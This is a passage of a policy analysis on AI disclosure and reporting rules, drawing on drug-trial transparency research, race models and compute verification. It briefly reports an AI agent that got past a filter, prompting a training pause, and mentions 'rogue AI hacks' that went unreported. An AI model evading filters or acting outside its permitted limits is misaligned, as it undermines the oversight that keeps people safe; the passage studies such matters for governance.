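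Guha and colleagues, mostly Stanford researchers, argue that this burden falls more heavily on small developers. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over many products. They cite a US order requiring government agencies to list their uses of AI, which large agencies managed more easily than small ones. If disclosure costs enough, they add, it works like a licence or a ban, because only a few organisations can afford to develop AI. They also worry that duties on researchers and open-source developers would slow public understanding of large AI models, much of which comes from these groups.

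They are also concerned that if each new version requires a lot of manual paperwork, developers will release updates less often, including those that fix faults. Users could wait longer for improvements even if the number of training runs stays the same.

The usual reply is that compute thresholds exempt small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year, so compliance would be a small fraction of development costs. It notes that these companies already assess risks when they plan a run, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little work.

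How well this reply works depends on the threshold. If reporting cost $1 million per run, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 0.2% to 0.8% of the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, but 2% to 8% of the cost of a run of 10^25. Some of the companies above the lower threshold are also relatively small. Epoch AI's list of 33 models covers about a dozen developers, including Mistral, Inflection and Z.ai. Z.ai spent $216 million in a year on all its research and development computing, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

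A fixed threshold will also exempt fewer companies as chips improve and a run of a given size becomes cheaper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumes that governments will raise the threshold so that it continues to cover only the largest runs. Guha and colleagues expect pressure to lower it if regulators are concerned with abilities, because better methods let small AI models do what only large ones could do before. A single threshold can't both cover small models with dangerous abilities and exempt small developers. A government could instead ask less of small companies above the threshold, as US securities law does for "smaller reporting companies".

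A real reporting burden may not stop many runs. A developer that expects a surplus of $20 million from a run would still train if reporting cost $1 million. The burden matters most for developers that are already close to abandoning a run, and for those that could avoid reporting by training a slightly smaller model.

### How to measure the effect

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* mentions that European and US rules could make companies less willing to release AI models above the thresholds, but it doesn't estimate by how much. The simplest check, comparing its forecast with the actual number of models, would reveal little because the forecast range is so wide. If reporting rules removed a third of the median forecast of 165 models, the remaining 110 would still be within that range.

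A better method is to look for clustering just below a threshold. If a duty begins at 10^25 operations, some developers may stop at 9 × 10^24 to avoid it. Nvidia did something similar when it responded to US export controls by designing slower chips that fell below the limit, as Guha and colleagues recount. A researcher would count the AI models just below and just above the threshold and compare those counts with the numbers expected without the rule.

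The past distribution of training compute provides such a baseline. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found that developers as a group use about 8 to 13 times as much compute on models that are ten times as large, so each tenfold band of size should contain roughly the same number of models. If many models fell just below 10^25 operations and few just above, and this pattern appeared only after the rule took effect, the rule would be the likely cause. The comparison over time is necessary because developers also like round numbers. For example, Inflection reported exactly 10^25 operations for one of its models.

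The main obstacle is measuring training compute. When developers don't disclose enough for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations might be estimated at 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25, and errors that large would hide any cluster just below the threshold. Epoch rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models on its list. Using only those would leave too few models, and the developers that disclose enough for precise estimates may also be the least inclined to avoid a reporting duty. The authority's own records wouldn't help much, since developers below the threshold don't have to report.

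Clustering would also show only that developers had made runs smaller, not how many runs they had abandoned. It is likely to occur only among developers planning runs near the threshold, because a company planning a run of 10^27 operations won't cut it to a hundredth of that size to avoid filing a notification.

Another approach is to compare the periods before and after a rule takes effect. EU duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. If the duties matter only once the Commission enforces them, the change should appear after 2 August 2026.

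Other events around those dates could produce the same change. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Someone looking only at the dates might attribute this break in the trend to the EU. Similarly, OpenAI paused training in September 2026, a few weeks after EU enforcement began, but it announced the pause after one of its agents got past a filter.

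Researchers can deal with such coincidences by comparing models that a rule covers with similar ones that it doesn't. The comparison group could be models that Chinese companies offer only in China, because EU duties don't apply to them. If releases of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP slowed among companies that sell in Europe but not among those that sell only in China, the evidence for an effect would be stronger, though not conclusive, because US export controls affect how many chips Chinese companies can buy.

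The small number of runs also makes deterrence hard to detect. Suppose a normal year has 30 runs above 10^26, each independent of the others. The count would vary by five or six from year to year through chance alone. A fall from one year to the next would have to be about 15 runs, or half the total, to stand out clearly. The effect of a rule that stopped one run in ten would go unnoticed for many years.

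All these comparisons rely on public AI models, so they measure releases. To measure how many runs disclosure deters, researchers would need to know about unreleased runs before and after results became public. A government could collect this information by requiring confidential notification of every large run for a few years before publishing anything. It could then publish results for one group of developers, chosen at random, and for the others a year or two later. The confidential reports would provide a baseline, and the difference between the groups would show the effect of publicity separately from the burden of reporting. If the reports also listed each test, the same data would show whether developers had stopped training, stopped testing or only stopped releasing their models.

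## How disclosed results change what rivals do

The calculations so far assume that only customers react to a developer's published results, but competitors react too. After seeing that another company's project failed, a competitor may drop a similar project, start one that avoids the same mistake, or copy the parts that worked. The company that published loses some of its lead, and the prospect of that loss is one more reason not to start a project. Results also show competitors how close they are to each other, and those that are nearly level may speed up.

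Some of these reactions reduce the number of projects without any loss to research. Suppose ten companies each plan to spend $50 million on the same idea, and the idea doesn't work. If the first company to discover this keeps quiet, the ten may spend $500 million in total learning the same thing. If it publishes before the others begin, the other nine cancel their projects and no knowledge is lost. In the single-company model, by contrast, nobody ever sees the results of a deterred trial.

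### When a competitor's project fails

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed about 10,600 drug projects in Phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. For each quarter, he recorded whether the company dropped its project and whether a competitor had recently announced dropping a related one. He then compared projects up to two quarters after such an announcement with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose competitors had made none.

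Companies' responses to a rival's failed drug depended on how it was related to their own projects. They dropped projects at more than twice the usual rate if the failed drug was for the same disease and acted on the same biological target. The rate rose by 17% if the failed drug had the same target but was for a different disease, and didn't change on average if it was for the same disease but had a different target. For all failures involving the same target, Krieger writes that the rate rose by 23%, but the coefficient he reports corresponds to a rise of nearly a third.

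A company that cared only about competition would have been more likely to continue developing its drug after a rival dropped out, since the rival's exit leaves more of the market to the others. Krieger found this only where there were few competitors, where companies reacted this way after the failure of a rival's drug that treated the same disease but had a different target.

Krieger estimates that learning from rivals' failures led companies to redirect over $2 billion of investment, and that without it they would have run 3.7% more quarters of Phase 2 trials. Companies were no more likely to drop projects in the three quarters before news of a failure than at other times, which suggests that they were reacting to the news rather than independently finding the same flaw in their own drugs at about the same time.

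In this study, the news was that a competitor had given up on a drug, whether or not it published detailed results. A register that recorded abandoned training runs could therefore affect rivals even without a results database, but only if each entry described the method the developer had tried. Rivals would learn much less from a name, a date and an amount of compute than drug companies learn from the target of a failed drug.

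In *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023) found that drug companies abandon ongoing trials more often when more of their competitors have disclosed results from closely related trials. The study also found that, when competitors have disclosed such results, companies become less likely to disclose their own, especially if they face many competitors.

### The US law of 2007

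The 2007 law widened compulsory registration and made reporting results compulsory for the first time. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, studied its effect on company-sponsored projects between 2002 and 2012. A before-and-after comparison would also have picked up the effects of the 2008 financial crisis, so they needed a comparison group. They reasoned that academic researchers had already made many trials public, because leading journals had announced in 2004 that they would reject unregistered ones. The law would therefore add the most information about diseases studied mainly by companies, and little about those that universities studied a great deal.

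After the law, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project. They suspended more projects and started fewer for diseases studied mainly by companies than for other diseases. *Clinical trial transparency* (2025), a summary by NEOMA, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that the number of new trials kept growing each year, but more slowly.

The law also seems to have changed how companies interpreted a competitor's failure. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend its own project when competitors suspended theirs, perhaps because it saw an opening in the market, but afterwards it was more likely to. Hsu and colleagues conclude that detailed results let companies learn why others had failed. The response was stronger among companies that were short of money or new to a disease, which had the most to gain from other companies' experience.

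A weak point in this explanation is that the law didn't require companies to publish results for most drugs that failed in Phase 2. Most such drugs never win approval, and according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, the law required results only for trials of approved products, from September 2008. It required registration from December 2007. Companies may have learned about failures from results that others posted voluntarily, or from the wider registration that began at about the same time. Hsu and colleagues reply that companies already knew which rival projects existed, and that the details were new. Either way, the study measures the combined effect of the registration and results requirements.

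It also tries to estimate the effects on patients. NEOMA reports that serious side effects fell by half for drugs developed between 2007 and 2017. To estimate what patients lost, the researchers compared diseases for which growth in trials had slowed sharply with diseases for which it had hardly changed. They calculate that if the first group had received as much research as the second, patients would have gained 7.6 million years of healthy life, an 8.27% reduction in the burden of those diseases.

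NEOMA's account presents this as a hidden drawback of transparency. The paper also reports a benefit of similar size, an 8.76% reduction in health loss from diseases whose drugs had improved most in safety. The two percentages refer to different groups of diseases, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The estimate of 7.6 million years also depends on the assumption that more trials would have brought the same health gains in both groups, though some diseases are much harder to treat.

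### Adding results to an existing register

A rule that took effect on 18 January 2017 extended mandatory reporting of trial results to unapproved drugs. It requires results from every covered trial, even if the company never seeks approval for the product, as FDA Law Blog's *FDAAA Asked & NIH Answered* explains. Results are usually due a year after researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. Phase 1 trials, which are small early trials that mainly test safety, are exempt.

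Registration had been compulsory for nearly ten years by then, so the rule can show the effect of adding results to an existing register but not the effect of notification. The AI equivalent would be a country that already had a register of training runs and began to require evaluation results. In the single-company model, a register alone deters trials, but adding a results database to it makes more of them worthwhile. A rise in trials after 2017 is therefore compatible with the model.

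Wang (2024), in *Learning from Failure*, found a rise in new trials. The study compares medical conditions for which sponsors had posted few of the required results by the end of 2016 with conditions for which they had posted more. The rule brought more new information about the first group, and from 2017 the number of new trials for those conditions rose by 11.9% relative to the others. The result held when Wang left out trials, conditions or years affected by COVID-19. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, and the difference became clear a year after it took effect, when results from the newly covered trials were due.

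The increase came from drugs that researchers had already tested or that the FDA had already approved. Trials involving at least one entirely new drug showed no significant change. Wang calls this a "fast-follow" strategy, in which sponsors build on what others have tried.

Two further findings suggest that sponsors were learning from the results. Descriptions of new trials became more similar to descriptions of other sponsors' earlier trials when those trials had posted results, but hardly more similar when they had not. The increase was also concentrated in medical conditions for which the sponsor had run few trials and so had the most to learn.

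Some sponsors reacted differently. Those that had started the most covered trials before the government issued the rule, and so had the most to reveal, afterwards started fewer covered trials than other sponsors did, but their total number of new trials was no different. They seem to have shifted towards trials whose results they could keep private, which fits the concern that publication reduces a company's lead.

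Wang's comparison can't show how much the total number of trials changed. Suppose each group of conditions had 1,000 new trials a year, and the rule only led sponsors to move 56 of them from the second group to the first. The first would then have 1,056 and the second 944, a rise of 11.9% relative to the second group, although the total stayed the same. The study is therefore better evidence that published failures redirect research than that they increase it.

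If the additional trials concern only existing drugs, they may contribute less to later research. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, found that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs later. They also note that incremental candidates are easier to evaluate, which is one reason companies may prefer them. A disclosure rule could therefore increase the number of trials while doing little to increase the research that others learn most from.

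### Waiting for someone else's results

A company that expects competitors to publish soon may postpone its own project. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that the 2017 rule slowed drug development this way. They illustrate the argument with a model of two companies that can each run a trial now or later.

This example uses their model with invented figures. Each company's trial costs 30 and has a 40% chance of a success worth 100, so running it immediately brings an expected profit of 10. The market is large enough for both companies. The two drugs are so closely related that if one succeeds, the other's chance of success rises to 88%, and if one fails, the other's chance drops to 8%.

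Suppose one company runs its trial now and a second waits. If the first must publish its result, the second runs its own trial only if the first succeeds. The first has a 40% chance of success, which would make the second company's trial worth 58, so waiting is worth 23.2 on average before allowing for the delay. Even if the delay cuts any profit by 30%, waiting is worth 16.2, compared with 10 for acting now. If the first company keeps its result secret, the second learns nothing by waiting, and the delay reduces its average profit from 10 to 7.

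Disclosure makes each drug company want the other to run its trial first. They may take turns in equilibrium, or each may choose at random whether to start immediately, with a 65% chance of doing so if half of all results become public and a 32% chance if all do. Disclosure spares companies some hopeless trials but delays good ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that full disclosure can be worse for society than partial disclosure when the public would benefit greatly from early access to successful drugs.

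A similar delay can occur even if the drugs have nothing in common. If the market has room for only one profitable drug, a company may wait to see whether its competitor succeeds before spending any money.

In their data, the rule increased reporting. The share of company-sponsored Phase 2 trials with public results within two years of completion rose from 68% to 78%, and for unsuccessful trials from 60% to 75%. At the same time, the median length of a Phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of Phase 1 trials that led to another trial of the same drug within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Cancer trials that had been under way for two years were recruiting patients at fewer than four sites on average, down from about eight.

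These are before-and-after comparisons, so rising costs or new trial methods could also explain the slowdown. Part of it came in 2015 and 2016, after the government announced the rule but before it took effect. Two results make waiting a more convincing explanation. Trials without a company sponsor, such as those run by universities, also reported more results after 2017 but hardly slowed. And in cancer research, company trials slowed most when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, a pattern that appeared only after the rule.

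The rise in new trials that Wang found is compatible with this slowdown. Wang counted trials by all kinds of sponsors, and more trials can begin even if each takes longer. Wang also compared medical conditions with each other, and that method can't detect a slowdown that affects all conditions equally.

Krieger, on the other hand, thought drug companies had little reason to wait, because waiting uses up patent protection and trials already take a long time. But his data end before the 2017 rule, and waiting may have become attractive only once companies could expect competitors' failures to appear by a known date.

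### Earlier publication of patent applications

Patent law provides evidence from outside medicine. Until 2000, the US patent office generally kept an application secret until it granted the patent. Since then, under a 1999 law, it has published most applications 18 months after filing, so competitors often see an invention earlier. Wang's review of research on this change reports that inventors built on each other's work more, duplicated less of it and brought ideas to market more efficiently. Government secrecy orders on inventions, by contrast, reduced and delayed later inventions in the same field.

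Other studies found that compulsory publication discourages invention. Hsu and colleagues cite work by Kim and Valentine among studies in which companies invest less when they must reveal their research. Wang cites Kim and Valentine as evidence for both sides, because a company gains from reading its rivals' patent applications and loses when rivals read its own. Whether a company gains overall depends on which effect is larger.

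These patent studies are only loosely comparable to AI evaluations. Companies choose which inventions to patent, and they mostly choose successes, so the studies provide little evidence about the effects of publishing failures. Patent owners also receive protection against copying, which AI developers don't get by publishing evaluation results.

### Racing when rivals are close

Drug companies that learn about a rival may stop, copy or wait. In models of AI races, teams may also respond by cutting corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's care.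 Teams may also dislike each other, and at the extreme they regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's ability and about their own. The effect is easiest to see with two teams that dislike each other as much as possible. In this example, each team's ability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, with every value equally likely. The table gives the average risk of disaster for two upper limits, calculated from the rules above.

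| What the teams know | Upper limit of 2 | Upper limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's ability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Both teams' ability | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know each other's abilities, the stronger team takes as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1, its care level is only 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 1, it can be completely careful and still win. This knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer.

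The table also shows that much of the added danger comes from teams learning about themselves. AI developers already know how their own models perform, so a disclosure rule would move them from the second row to the third. That raises the risk from 33% to 42% when differences in ability can be large, but doesn't change the average risk when they are small. The model is therefore a weaker argument against disclosure than its general conclusion suggests.

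Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalize Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. They vary how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, which they call the decisiveness of the race. They also find that public information makes rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but take more risks if they discover that they are close. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, and publishing information about ability can also do the most harm in them.

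Both models deal with information about ability, such as capability benchmark results or the size of a run. Alignment evaluations and safeguard tests instead show something about how careful a developer has been. In both models, teams choose their level of care without seeing each other's choices, and no customer or government punishes a careless team. The models therefore leave out one of the main reasons for publishing alignment and safeguard results, which is that outsiders could react to them.

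### Which findings could apply to AI developers

AI developers would probably also learn from rivals' disclosed failures, but the lessons would affect how they train models more than whether they do. A drug company that learns that a biological target is useless may have nothing left to develop for that disease, whereas an AI developer that learns that a training method fails can use another and still build a model to sell.

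How much rivals learn also depends on how detailed the published results are. The 2017 rule requires drug sponsors to post the full plan for the trial and its statistical analysis along with the results. A list of AI benchmark scores would show that a model did badly, but not why. Rivals could still learn about the effect of scale, however. If a register showed that a model was trained with 10^27 operations, and a database showed that it scored barely higher than one trained with 10^26, rivals could see that ten times as much compute had made little difference. At the chip prices that Denain and Wu assume, a run of that size costs more than $1 billion, so this information alone could lead rivals to decide against some large runs.

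Copying is probably a greater worry in AI than in medicine. Hsu and colleagues note that the FDA typically gives the maker of a new drug exclusive rights for at least five years after approval, which limits what competitors can gain from its success. AI developers have no comparable exclusive right to a training method. They would lose little by publishing scores alone, but they could lose much of their lead by also describing how they trained the model. The details that make a database more useful to other researchers therefore also help a contributing developer's rivals catch up.

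AI companies, at least the leading ones, seem less likely than drug companies to wait for a rival's published result. In the two-company example, a company waits only if the delay costs it less than about 57% of its profit. A drug can remain valuable for years after a delayed start, but an AI model that arrives a year late has to compete with the next generation of models. Smaller developers might still wait, since they can't afford to repeat an expensive mistake, and Hsu and colleagues found that companies with little money responded most to others' failures.

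The rise that Wang found is the hardest result to apply to AI. It is an average over many medical conditions and sponsors, and the sponsors with the most to reveal started fewer covered trials. In medicine, many other sponsors could make up for this drop, but only about a dozen developers carry out large AI runs, and the leaders do many of them. If the leading companies carried out 24 of 30 large runs in a year and then cut their number by a tenth, the others would have to increase theirs by 40% to keep the total the same. Wang's sponsors seem to have kept up their total by choosing trials that the rule didn't cover, and AI developers could do the same by turning to models below the compute threshold.

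Because there are so few developers, each can also follow the others closely, which makes the racing models more relevant to AI than to most drug research. Rivals can already test released models, but a register and database would add information about models that are still in training or that the developer has kept back. A developer might learn from this information that a competitor is about to overtake it. Publishing results a year later, as the drug rule allows, would remove most of the information's value in a race, but it would also make the results less useful to customers, who might by then be using a newer model.

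## What happens when reporting is incomplete

When some developers don't obey a disclosure rule, customers learn less and rivals get less warning. The rule also deters fewer runs, because a developer that expects to hide a bad result has less reason to avoid a run that might produce one.

Incomplete reporting also makes it hard to tell how many runs a rule has stopped. If developers report 30 large runs one year and 24 the next, they may have carried out six fewer runs, or they may have carried out 30 again and left six unreported. The number of runs on the register can also rise when the actual number has fallen. If developers carry out 30 runs one year and report 60% of them, then carry out 25 the next year and report 80%, the number on the register rises from 18 to 20.

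### Missing results and uncollected fines

In spring 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely subject to the US reporting requirement had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, although their deadline had passed. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for more than 3,000 trials, to ask them to comply voluntarily.

University of Oxford researchers examined 4,209 clinical trials in 2020 and found that over 2,400 had breached the rules, mostly by reporting late or not at all. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* cites another count from that year, in which 31.6% of trials had no reported results. The counts use different methods, but neither suggests that the missing share has fallen much since.

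At $10,000 a day, a sponsor whose clinical trial results are two years late could owe $7.3 million, but the FDA seems to have collected no fines. As of July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties listed eight notices of noncompliance, the last formal warning before a fine, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Some years earlier, UCLA Anderson Review estimated that the FDA could have imposed at least $37.43 billion in fines.

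A single warning can prompt other sponsors to report. Bruckner's *The potential impact of FDA enforcement on clinical trial reporting* presents research by Nicholas DeVito on the FDA's first notice, sent in April 2021 to Acceleron, a small biotech company whose results were nearly three years late. Acceleron submitted them the next day. In the following week, sponsors posted results for 91 trials, the highest weekly total on record. Reporting stayed unusually high for about a month and then returned to normal. This is one episode, but it suggests that many sponsors had results they could have posted at any time.

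In *Clinical Trial Data Reporting*, Patel compares the situation of trial sponsors to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. A sponsor benefits from reading other sponsors' results and from keeping its own secret. If nobody enforces the duty to report, each sponsor has a reason to withhold its results, and all lose the chance to learn from the others.

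The studies of the 2007 and 2017 rules measured reactions to a duty that many sponsors didn't meet. If every sponsor had complied, both the gain in information and the effect on new trials could have been larger.

### How competition affects what companies report

*Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) examines whether drug companies disclose less when they face more competition. The study covers trials that began between 2007 and 2019 and looks for their results in registries, journals and conference records. Kao treats the FDA's approval of a rival drug under priority review, a faster procedure for important drugs, as a sudden increase in competition. Companies can't predict the exact date of such an approval, so a change in reporting just afterwards is probably a response to it.

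Companies were 13% less likely to report their results after a rival's approval. If they would otherwise have reported 30 trials in 100, they reported about 26. Companies that did report took longer. Kao found the decline among both strong and weak projects, and concludes that companies were keeping information from rivals and protecting later patent claims. She estimates that companies would have disclosed the results of another 1,374 trials without the effect of competition.

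Competition also made the trials less informative. In highly competitive markets, companies were less likely to assign patients to treatments randomly or to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. This makes the results less useful to rivals, but also to doctors.

But rivalry can't explain all the missing results. According to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail to*, the Oxford researchers found that universities, hospitals and governments broke the rules far more often than companies did. In Kao's data, however, companies disclosed results about 25% less often than public sponsors. The two studies count different things. If a university team publishes its results in a journal but never posts them on ClinicalTrials.gov, Kao's study counts them as disclosed, while the Oxford study counts the team as breaking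 the rule.

Sponsors that neglect to report good results also make it easier for others to hide bad ones. In the drug-company example with a register and a results database, 100 trials gave 40 good results, 20 inconclusive ones and 40 bad ones, and readers took silence as proof of a bad result. Suppose instead that companies neglect to report a fifth of the good and inconclusive results, and deliberately hide half of the bad ones. Of the 32 companies that are then silent, 10 have a good drug. Readers therefore put the chance that a silent company's drug is good at 31% instead of zero, and a company that hides a bad result earns about $10 million instead of nothing.

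*Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures* (Rathee, Malik and Salandra, 2025) examines companies that must publish results on ClinicalTrials.gov. These companies tended to report sooner when competition increased, but they also changed their trial records after the trials had ended (University of Bath, *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures*). Some edited their research objectives or supported their disclosures with positively worded papers (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). A company that changes the stated objective after seeing the data can make a disappointing trial look like a success.

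The finding on timing conflicts with Kao's, perhaps because Kao's sample includes many trials with no legal deadline. A company with no duty to report can gain by waiting, but one that must report may prefer to publish its own account first. For an AI results database, the altered objectives matter more than the timing. A developer could post every required result on time and still mislead readers by changing what it said the test was meant to show. Readers would need to see the original description of the test beside any later version.

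### How strictly to enforce a disclosure rule

In the 2018 model by Dahm and colleagues, an authority spends money searching for withheld results and fines any company it catches. Stricter enforcement is meant to reduce withholding, but in this model it also discourages companies from looking for information.

The following calculation, which is not from the paper, uses the earlier drug-company figures to illustrate this trade-off. It assumes that readers think no worse of a company that publishes nothing. A company with a bad result earns $25 million if the result stays hidden and nothing if it comes out. Suppose the authority discovers one hidden result in ten, makes it public and imposes a $15 million fine. A company that is caught loses $40 million, which is the $25 million in earnings plus the fine, so hiding costs $4 million on average. Publishing would cost $25 million, so the company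 hides the result.

Four in ten trials end badly, so the rule lowers the value of running a trial by 1.6, from 30 to 28.4. If companies always complied, it would fall by 10. The weakly enforced rule therefore has 16% of the full deterrent effect but makes only 10% of bad results public.

Raising the fine makes this worse until it is high enough to make companies publish. With a fine of 65, hiding costs 9 on average and the value of a trial falls to 26.4. Fewer trials are worth their cost, yet companies still hide their bad results and the authority still finds one in ten. Publishing costs no more than hiding only once the fine reaches 225.

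Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may leave some selective reporting in place. A higher chance of detection may do harm even if monitoring costs nothing, and the largest possible fine isn't always best if society values the results that selective companies publish. They also find that the fine and the chance of detection may reinforce each other. A large fine that nobody expects to pay, like the one in US drug law, has little effect.

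In the earlier AI example, full transparency was enough to stop a run that would have cost 500 and produced a model worth 475. Under the weak enforcement described here, the run goes ahead. If the model then does badly in its tests, there is a nine in ten chance that outsiders never find out.

### Which AI developers have published training-data summaries

Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data on an official form. This requirement shows how leading developers respond to a duty to publish, although the summary contains no evaluation results.

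Most large AI developers did not at first comply with the mandate to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five summaries in March and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four of the five met the paper's standard, including those from Swiss AI and Hugging Face, whose teams are smaller than those of the large developers. The fifth, Microsoft's summary for its Phi model, did not.

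By July 2026 this had changed. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found summaries for 11 models from seven developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not used the form, though they described their training data in general terms elsewhere. No official list of summaries exists, so either count could have missed some.

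Neither article quotes a developer's reasons. Blankvoort and colleagues presume that companies took advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. Maynard points to a longer deadline, August 2027, for models already on the market when the duty began. That may explain why some older models are missing, but not why Anthropic's Fable 5 is, since it came out in June 2026. Several large companies filed shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, which fits the first explanation, although some of them had also just released new models.

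A developer may also withhold information for fear of being sued. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that breaking a disclosure rule can be the rational choice if complying would expose the developer to more serious copyright or privacy claims. The same could apply to a dangerous-capability evaluation that a court might later use as evidence. The penalty for not reporting then has to outweigh the expected cost of a lawsuit as well as the damage to the developer's reputation.

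Even if companies complied fully, outsiders would learn little about the amount of training data. The form has three size bands for text, and the largest begins at 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's most capable models, falls into the same band as SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. Maynard notes that nobody outside the company checks the answers.

### California's first year and New York City's hiring audits

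It is too early to measure compliance with California's SB 53, because the state's first annual summary of confidential incident reports is not due until 2027. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, argues that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that developers give it enough information about serious incidents.

Some reports are missing because the law never required them. In a September 2026 headline, the San Francisco news site Mission Local said that California's law had not covered "the first rogue AI hacks" (cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). A developer can therefore comply fully with the law without having to report an incident that the public would want to know about.

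Verification is another weak point. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation and that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody can check. The paper still considers the incentive to mislead weak, because published frameworks give regulators a written record to use if a claim proves false. But someone has to discover that the claim is false, which is less likely for a model that never leaves the company. Giving outside evaluators access can help. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report.

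New York City has a disclosure law with very few visible results. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the audit is public. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits appeared in the six months after the law took effect in July 2023. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

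Nineteen seems very low for a city of that size, but the compliance rate can't be calculated because no list shows which employers use such tools. The rest may have ignored the law, concluded that it didn't apply to them, or stopped using the tools. Only the last would be a deterrence effect. A database of AI model results would have the same flaw if there were no register of training runs.

The nineteen audits may also be hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, and largely let the auditor choose the evidence.

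### What an authority can check about reported compute

An AI developer is also the first to judge whether a rule covers it, by estimating the compute of its training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the arrangements in the EU, the UK and, until 2025, the United States all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check that those figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

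A wrong figure may be an honest mistake. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't always track the exact compute they use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier answers would take too much memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations on paper may therefore involve 1.5 × 10^25 on the chips. An authority comparing the developer's estimate with the data centre's records would see a 50% gap even though nobody had lied.

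The most practical evidence comes from companies that rent out computing power. Their billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long, and an authority can use them to estimate the number of operations. One provider's records don't cover work in the developer's own data centres or with another provider, so they can support a report about a particular run but can't prove that the developer reported every run.

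Electricity use is a cruder check. A large run draws a lot of power for weeks, but so do some other computing jobs, such as climate simulations. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though the data centre's operator cooperated in those tests.

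It is harder to prove that a run did not take place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the developer provides verified records of all the work its data centres did. Suppose the data centres could have carried out 3 × 10^25 operations in a given period, and the records show that 2.5 × 10^25 went to serving customers and other work unrelated to the run in question. The remaining 5 × 10^24 is too little for a run of 10^25. The method requires the authority to know about all the developer's computing capacity, and the verified records would have to be detailed without exposing trade secrets.

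Chips that securely count their own operations would make such checks more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to come into use. The count would confirm only the size of a run, so an authority would need other evidence to know whether the developer had tested the model and reported the results honestly.

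### Improvements after training

An accurate report of training compute can still mislead readers about what a model can do, because a model's abilities also depend on how people use it. With more compute during inference, when the trained model produces answers, it can work through a problem in many more steps, or produce many answers and pick the best. A short extra round of training can prepare it to do this well, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that such training can improve performance considerably at little cost.

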